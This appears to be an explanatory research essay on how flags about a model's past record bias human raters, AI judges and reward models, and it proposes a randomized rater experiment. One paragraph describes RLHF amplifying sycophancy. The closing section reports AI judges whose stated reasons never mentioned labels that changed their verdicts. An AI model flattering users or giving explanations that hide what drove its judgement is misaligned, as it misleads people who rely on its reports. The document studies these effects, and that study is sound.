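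Related models are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues distinguished pairs of Meta's Llama models with 61% to 72% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that even models trained on identical data can be distinguishable, sometimes just because of a different random seed. However, Sun and colleagues could barely separate responses from one model under different sampling settings. A penalty on a very similar version of the same model would therefore be harder to learn from style.

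These classifiers also had an easier task than a reward model would, because they learned from correct model names, while a reward model would have only the flagged model's slightly lower win rate to learn from. But a reward model would only need to pick up on one of the flagged model's common habits, not identify the model itself.

Suppose that the flagged model uses bulleted lists in 60% of its responses and its rivals use them in 20%, that lists make no difference to quality, and that every comparison is between the flagged model and an equally good rival. If lists are the only clue available to the reward model, the penalty it learns for a list is approximately

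$$0.4 \times \frac{0.6 - 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.29$$

The numerator is the difference in how often the models use lists, and the denominator is the share of pairs in which exactly one response has a list. This shortcut works because, as Xing shows, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to nearly even pairs is much like ordinary least-squares regression. Any response with a list now scores about 0.29 lower than it should, even if nobody has flagged its model.

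Prolific found a similar mixing of style and overall model strength in real votes. Across all votes, each standard deviation of extra flattery multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.33. Controlling for the overall strength of the two models reduced the figure to 1.12, so about 60% of the apparent effect of flattery came from differences between the models. A reward model trained on the pooled votes could learn the whole effect as a preference for flattery.

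Training the chat model can then magnify a small penalty. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that, in the ideal case, a change of $\Delta r$ in a response's reward multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. For a chat model that would otherwise use lists half of the time, the learned penalty of 0.29 would reduce that share to 36% if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and to about 5% if $\lambda$ is 0.1. Both values of $\lambda$ are illustrative, and real training only approximates the ideal case.

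Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF makes a behaviour more common when it tends to go with high reward among the starting model's responses, but the change is negligible if the starting model nearly always or almost never behaves that way. So a learned penalty on lists would matter most for a chat model that uses them only some of the time.

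### Swapping choices at random

Wu also measured how much mislabeled data a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them. Wu then trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons.

The reward margin is the average gap between a model's scores for the chosen and the rejected responses. Swapping 16% of the training pairs halved the margin for the smaller model, while the larger one required 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher, fell by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points with 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs swapped.

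A short calculation shows how the margin can shrink so much while accuracy hardly changes. If someone swaps a share $s$ of the choices, a response that used to win with probability $p$ now wins with probability

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

With $s$ at 16%, a 95% favourite becomes an 80% favourite, which cuts its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale by about half. A 60% favourite falls to 57%. Any favourite remains the favourite as long as $s$ is below 50%, so the reward model's ranking mostly stays the same, but with smaller gaps between responses.

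A history label looks harmless by this standard. Even if every comparison were between two evenly matched responses, one of them labelled, a penalty of 0.4 would change only about 10% of choices. Wu had to swap more than that to halve the margin of the more fragile model.

But random swaps are only a rough guide to a penalty that always counts against the flagged response. If a flagged response would win 55% of its comparisons, swapping 10% of the choices at random lowers that to 54%, while a penalty of 0.4 lowers it to 45%. With random swaps, collecting more ratings averages out the errors and makes the true favourite clear, but with the penalty it only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

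Random swaps also affect easy and close pairs equally often, whereas a label changes more choices in close ones. To test how much this matters, Wu swapped either the easiest 30% of pairs or the hardest 30%. Swapping the easiest pairs made the smaller reward model disagree with the one trained on clean data on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the hardest made it disagree on 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all pairs at random. Ordinary errors in preference data aren't spread evenly either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

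A third difference is that a penalty tied to one model's writing could teach reward models to wrongly score that model's style lower. Random swaps wouldn't teach them this, because the swaps are unrelated to who wrote a response. In Wu's experiment, random swaps made the reward models less confident, but not confidently wrong more often.

Wu's two reward models are small by current standards, since companies typically use ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters or more. The larger of the two tolerated more swaps, and still larger models may tolerate even more. But a larger model might also be better at recognising a flagged model's style, so tolerating more random errors wouldn't necessarily protect it from a systematic one.

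Serious errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that manual inspection revealed only months after release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Bias from a history label could be harder to detect than random swaps in the preference data, because a biased reward model might score higher on the usual tests. If the raters who made the test comparisons also saw the label, a reward model that had learned the penalty would predict their choices better than one that hadn't.

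Checking how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the data wouldn't help either. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena and found small inconsistencies that no single score per model could explain ($p$ = 0.008). This kind of check can't detect a constant penalty, because a model that loses 0.4 in every pairing gets the same results as one that is 0.4 worse. To tell whether a flagged model's responses are worse or raters are marking them down, a developer needs some other source of information, because more comparisons with the same labels would have the same problem.

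## An experiment that would settle the matter, and what to show raters until then

A company that already pays people to rate responses could run the missing experiment as part of a normal project by attaching different histories to the same responses and comparing the scores. The raters should be working contractors using their usual interface, because volunteers on a research site don't risk losing work by disagreeing with the company.

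### Four conditions

A computer would randomly assign each contractor to one of four conditions, which differ only in the line above each response:

| Condition | Line above the response |
|---|---|
| No label | (none) |
| Neutral label | "We evaluated this model last month." |
| Flagged before | "We flagged this model for inaccuracy last month." |
| Flagged, then cleared | "We flagged this model for inaccuracy last month. A second review cleared it." |

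All of these lines are true if the company chooses a model that it flagged and later cleared, so nobody has to invent a bad record. The third line still misleads contractors because it leaves out the clearance. The lines describe the model, not the response, so they can go above both good and bad answers. A follow-up could use a label about the response itself, such as "An earlier reviewer rejected this response", which should have a larger effect.

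The experiment includes a neutral label because any extra line might change how people read. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether source labels change trust in health answers, also showed AI models a meaningless tag in place of the source. The models attended even more to this tag than to a label naming a human or an AI. The effect of the flag is therefore best measured by comparing the flagged condition with the neutral one, rather than with no label.

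The cleared condition tests whether raters still lower their scores after a flag has been overturned. A rater who treated the flag as evidence should mostly stop marking the response down once a second review has overturned it. If scores stay just as low, that looks more like anchoring or lingering distrust. A small remaining drop would prove little, because a rater may reasonably doubt the second review.

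### Responses of known quality

Half of the responses should be easy to check, like the answer about bread dough, and half should need expertise, like an answer about tax law. Both halves should include sound responses, responses with planted errors and a few terrible ones. Experts would grade them all beforehand without seeing any label.

Expert grades are an imperfect standard for difficult work. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, had specialists compare unlabelled work from their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the specialists agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Planted errors are a more reliable standard because the researchers know exactly what is wrong.

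Half of the contractors in each condition would give absolute ratings from 1 to 7. The other half would compare pairs of responses in which only one, chosen at random by the computer, has the line above it. Most pairs should be close in quality, since a penalty changes the most choices in close pairs.

### Attention, suspicion and debriefing

Contractors who never notice the line can't react to it, so after the last rating the researchers should ask each one which of the three lines they saw, if any. Asking earlier would draw attention to the line. Contractors who answer wrongly should stay in the main analysis, because some raters would overlook a real label too. Removing them would also make the groups less comparable, since a flag may be easier to remember than a neutral line.

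Eye-tracking would show more about how raters use the label. Sun and colleagues recorded the gaze of 40 people as they read health answers. When the label named an AI as the author, participants looked more at the answer and less at the label than when it named a human. A discouraging label may therefore prompt closer reading, which would support the idea that raters search harder for faults. Gaze recording needs a laboratory, but a company could easily log how long contractors spend on each response and what they look up.

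Contractors might also guess the purpose and deliberately ignore the label, or lower their scores because they think the company wants them to. Keeping each contractor in one condition helps, because the line they see never changes. The researchers should ask "What do you think this project was for?" before they mention the label, and have someone who doesn't know which condition each contractor was in sort the answers. If the effect is much larger among contractors who guessed correctly, it may partly reflect a wish to please.

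Debriefing has to wait until everyone has finished, because contractors talk to one another. The company should then explain to them what the line left out and why, and let them withdraw their ratings without losing pay. The resubmission trial also concealed its purpose, but its participants were students hoping for an invitation. Contractors depend on the work for income, so they need a guarantee in advance that nothing in the project will count against them.

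### How many raters

The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For absolute ratings, with one rating per person and the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of raters in each condition is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

| Effect to detect | Where a similar size occurred | Raters per condition |
|---|---|---|
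| $d$ = 0.14 | Warning banner on a chatbot | About 800 |
| $d$ = 0.2 | "AI" label on health answers | About 392 |
| $d$ = 0.29 | Rejection notice on a paper (rough estimate) | About 187 |
| $d$ = 0.43 | Overselling compared with underselling a model | About 85 |

The most sensible target is an effect size ($d$) of 0.2, about the difference in the health experiment, where people gave answers an average trust score of 3.80 out of 5 with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label. Planning for 0.43 would be optimistic, because people gave the ratings behind that figure before they had used the model.

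The experiment needs fewer people if each contractor rates several responses. But one person's ratings tend to be similar, so 20 ratings from one contractor give less information than 20 from different people. If the correlation between ratings by the same person is $\rho$ and each person gives $m$ ratings, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 ratings each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, and the experiment needs about 1,880 ratings per condition, from 94 contractors.

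Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in how often raters choose the labelled response takes about 1,560 pairwise comparisons per condition. If each contractor makes 20 comparisons, with a correlation of 0.05 between comparisons by the same contractor, that rises to about 3,040, from 152 contractors. A fall to 45% corresponds to a penalty of only 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Detecting a penalty of 0.4 would take about 385 independent comparisons per condition.

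The four conditions together would require roughly 1,000 contractors. That is a large but feasible number, since NVIDIA used more than 6,400 raters for its preference dataset.

These numbers are for detecting an effect. To conclude that labels hardly matter, the researchers need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to be a concern. If the true effect is zero, showing that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2 takes about 430 raters per condition with one rating each, slightly more than detecting an effect of 0.2.

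More raters also can't make up for too few responses. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet made about 8,000 judgements in each condition, and seeing a low earlier score reduced its ratings by 0.71 points on average. But the 95% interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because there were only 20 texts and the earlier score affected some far more than others. An experiment with contractors should use at least 100 responses and show each contractor a random selection.

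### Separating the label from the rater and the response

A mixed model, which estimates average effects while allowing for differences between individual raters and responses, suits this design. If rater $i$ in condition $c$ scores response $j$ of difficulty $h$ (easy or hard), the score is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_c + \gamma_h + \delta_{ch} + u_i + v_j + w_{cj} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_c$ is the effect of the condition, $\gamma_h$ is the effect of difficulty, and $\delta_{ch}$ allows the label to have a different effect on easy and hard responses. The rater's general strictness is $u_i$, and $v_j$ reflects how good the response is. The term $w_{cj}$ lets the label affect some responses more than others, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining noise. For hard responses, the label effect is

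$$(\alpha_{\text{flagged}} + \delta_{\text{flagged, hard}}) - (\alpha_{\text{neutral}} + \delta_{\text{neutral, hard}})$$

Without $u_i$, the analysis would treat 20 scores from one harsh contractor as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, show how much such terms can matter. Seven of their ten AI judges gave their own work higher average scores than other models' work. The overall preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's work, and excluded two judges that hardly used the scale.

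For pairwise comparisons, a similar model predicts the log-odds that a rater chooses the labelled response.

### Which results would favour which view

| Measure | A bad record lowers scores | Raters judge the response | The record is useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy responses, flagged compared with neutral | Lower | Same | Almost the same |
| Hard responses, flagged compared with neutral | Lower | Lower only for raters without the expertise to judge them | Lower |
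| Distance from the known quality | Larger | Unchanged for competent raters | Smaller |
| Flagged, then cleared | Still lower | Same as neutral | Close to neutral |

The clearest evidence that a bad record lowers scores would be a drop in scores on sound, easily checked responses that persisted after the clearance. A contractor who can confirm that every fact is right has little reason to take off points for an old flag.

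The other two views are harder to separate because both predict small effects on easy responses and allow larger ones on hard responses. Accuracy is therefore a better test than the size of the effect. If contractors who see the flag find more planted errors and their scores move closer to the known quality, the flag has helped them. This comparison is fair only if the test responses contain about as many errors as the flagged model normally makes. If they contain too few, even contractors who use the flag sensibly will score them too low.

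A mixed result is quite likely. Labels might improve ratings of factual accuracy but unfairly lower ratings of tone, and a company would then want different rules for the two.

### Hiding the history

Until someone runs this experiment, the safest default is to hide a model's history from raters. If the history is informative, the developer can still apply it once, to the combined scores. Hiding it is also easy, because a flag is usually a separate field that software can leave off the screen. Hiding names takes more work. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, cite a team that needed two to eight hours to remove identifying details from each US health research proposal, plus two to four hours to check the result.

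The best evidence that hiding information changes judgements comes from the journal *Functional Ecology*. Between 2019 and 2022, authors submitted 3,739 papers without their names, and the journal sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. For a random half of the submissions, it added a title page identifying the authors. According to *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, papers from richer or more English-proficient countries did much better than others when reviewers knew the authors, but about the same when they didn't.

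Fox (2023) explains in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* that authors from richer countries lost an advantage when their names were hidden, while authors from poorer countries did equally well with or without their names. This is a reason to hide favorable information about models as well as flags and rejections. If raters learn that one model tops a leaderboard but nothing about the others, hiding the flags would leave that model's advantage in place.

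The trial tested hiding authors' identities, not earlier rejections, so it doesn't show how much hiding flags would change scores. It does show that imperfect blinding can still work. The gap between countries vanished even though about 60% of reviewers said they knew or suspected who the hidden authors were. Fox reports that 90% of their guesses were at least partly right.

### Leaving the choice to others

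A developer could let each project manager decide whether to show raters a model's history. Research on voluntary anonymity suggests this would help less than a fixed rule. Smirnova and colleagues studied 156,015 submissions to 57 physical science journals. The journals' publisher began encouraging authors to remove their names but didn't check whether they had. The journals adopted the policy at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet.

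For first authors with no earlier citations, positive reviews rose by 2.4% and acceptances by 5.6%. For authors with up to 100 citations, acceptances fell by 4.6%, while the changes for the most cited authors could be due to chance. Even among the most prestigious authors, who had the most to gain from being known, 19% removed their names. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about optional schemes, because the authors who benefit most are the least likely to hide their names.

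If hiding history labels is optional, managers could show clean records and hide bad ones, and raters would learn that a missing record probably means a bad one. Smirnova and colleagues discuss the same worry about optional anonymity for authors, who might all eventually reveal their names if anonymity became a sign of low status. A rule that hides every record avoids this problem.

### When style gives the model away

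Raters may still recognise a model by its writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in text from several models told to avoid them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 5.4, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used none. At that rate, a 300-word answer from GPT-4.1 would contain about three em dashes, which an experienced rater could easily notice.

Removing such marks would help only partly. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* found that formatting explained a moderate part of the differences between models and that the content of their answers differed too. But a rater's knowledge of a model's style goes out of date. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used only 0.29 em dashes per 1,000 words, so a rater who relied on dashes to spot the company's models would soon be wrong.

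A model's public reputation is harder to hide from raters than an internal flag, because they may recognize the model. A rater who correctly guesses that GPT-4.1 wrote an answer still doesn't know that the model recently failed a check. However, hiding the flag could lead some raters to guess at it from style alone. Smirnova and colleagues mention a similar side effect in hiring. Stopping employers from asking about criminal records widened the racial gap in employment, apparently because employers used race to guess who had a record. Nobody has shown that raters do anything comparable.

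### Rating first and revealing later

Some projects have a good reason to tell raters about a model's history eventually, such as learning whether they agree with an earlier flag. Their interfaces should record and lock a first score before revealing any of that history. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, excludes from its official rankings any votes cast after it reveals the models' names.

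The first score should stay in the training data even if the rater later changes it. When medical reviewers saw invented scores from other people, they revised almost half of their own, so keeping only the final score would undo much of the benefit. The revisions also give the company a rough measure of the label effect at no extra cost, though it would be an underestimate if people dislike contradicting themselves.

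Having raters write down their evidence before scoring may also help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five small AI judges that compared two summaries of the same document. The judges first saw false labels marking which summary came from an AI, and then the true ones. After the correction, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When they had to write notes with quotations and score only from those notes, which they could not edit, they changed 5% to 22%.

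Part of that improvement may come from ties. Most of the tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, and judges that locked their notes called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, while judges that gave a verdict directly almost never did. A tie was usually the right answer, but a judge that calls most pairs ties has fewer preferences for a label to reverse. Ties can't explain all of the improvement, because judges that assessed the summaries on four set criteria without locking notes also called about 71% to 84% of the unlabelled pairs ties, yet changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after the correction. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and there seems to be no similar trial with human raters. Still, writing down faults before choosing a score takes little effort and would make a rater's reasoning easier to check.

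### When raters need to know

Raters sometimes need to know about past problems for safety reasons. They deserve a warning before they read graphic material, and a rater checking whether a model still gives dangerous drug doses has to know what to look for.

The notice should then describe the task, not the earlier verdict on the model. "Check every dose against the reference table" directs raters' attention to the risk without revealing that the model has failed before. If the same instruction appears above every medical answer, raters also can't tell from it which responses somebody flagged. The company should keep scores from these checks separate from its ordinary preference data, or ask other raters for the preferences.

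Hiding earlier scores has a drawback. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* notes that human raters whose scores are noisy can sometimes use earlier scores to calibrate their own. Practice items with agreed scores would provide most of that benefit without showing raters an earlier verdict on the response they are reviewing.

### Would AI judges avoid the problem?

Replacing human raters with AI judges wouldn't remove label effects. In the closest test of a rejection label, from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The drop ranged from almost nothing for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet,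 whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points.

The average drop was 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, stories and factual answers. Code may be easier to judge on its merits, but the results for code varied too much between models for this to be more than a guess.

In a closer look at one story, the earlier score seemed to work as a verdict whose exact value didn't matter. GPT-4.1 switched from mostly giving 5 to giving 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one of the summaries, though, higher earlier scores led to higher new ones.

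Instructions to ignore the earlier score gave mixed results. On that summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points without the instruction and by 0.46 with it. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step increased the drop to 0.63. In a separate test on business messages, a false earlier classification cut accuracy from 76% to 68%, but the instruction prevented the loss. A company therefore can't assume that telling a judge to disregard a flag will work.

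A model's record on similar items can matter too. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed AI models three past cases, then had them decide borderline refund and insurance requests. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, changing their recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points. In a separate run with one model, the effect was 43 points for near-copies and 9 points for cases based on a different request. This fits the expectation that a flag on the response itself has more influence than a flag on the model's other work.

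Other experiments varied the apparent source. Chae and colleagues told ten AI judges that a selection of story elements was either their own or another model's, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), two judges chose between answers or stories with invented authors and dates. *Prestige over merit* (2025) had AI reviewers assess the same papers with and without the authors' identities.

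| What changed | Effect on AI judges | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier failing score, compared with none | 0.01 to 0.71 points lower out of 5 | *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* |
| Past decisions on near-copies, "approve" compared with "deny" | About 30 to 55 percentage points more approvals | Yao and colleagues |
| "Another language model", compared with "your own" | 0.43 points lower on a 7-point scale | Chae and colleagues |
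| Response dated 2025 or 1950 | Swapping the dates shifted choices by 4 to 30 percentage points towards the "new" one | Marioriyad and colleagues |
| Response by a human or an AI | Swapping the labels shifted choices by 4 to 22 percentage points towards the "human" one | Marioriyad and colleagues |
| False model names on blog posts | Shifts of up to 50 percentage points in choices and 12 in quality ratings | *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* |
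| Authors' identities revealed | 1.7 percentage points fewer recommendations to reject | *Prestige over merit* |

Some of these figures are uncertain because the samples were small. Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs per test, so a shift of 4 percentage points is a net change of four verdicts, and the experiment with false model names used only 30 blog posts. A label can also raise some scores and lower others. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

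AI judges may have learned some of this from people. In the health experiment, all eight AI judges, like the human participants, trusted answers more when they were labeled as written by a human. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences could pass on this reliance on labels, though their experiment doesn't test where the reliance comes from.

One practical advantage of AI judges is that a developer can run the same judge on the same response with and without the label, while a human rater can't forget what she has read. Developers need this test because they can't rely on a judge's explanations to show whether the label affected its verdict. In the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judges' stated reasons never mentioned the labels, even when swapping them changed the verdict.
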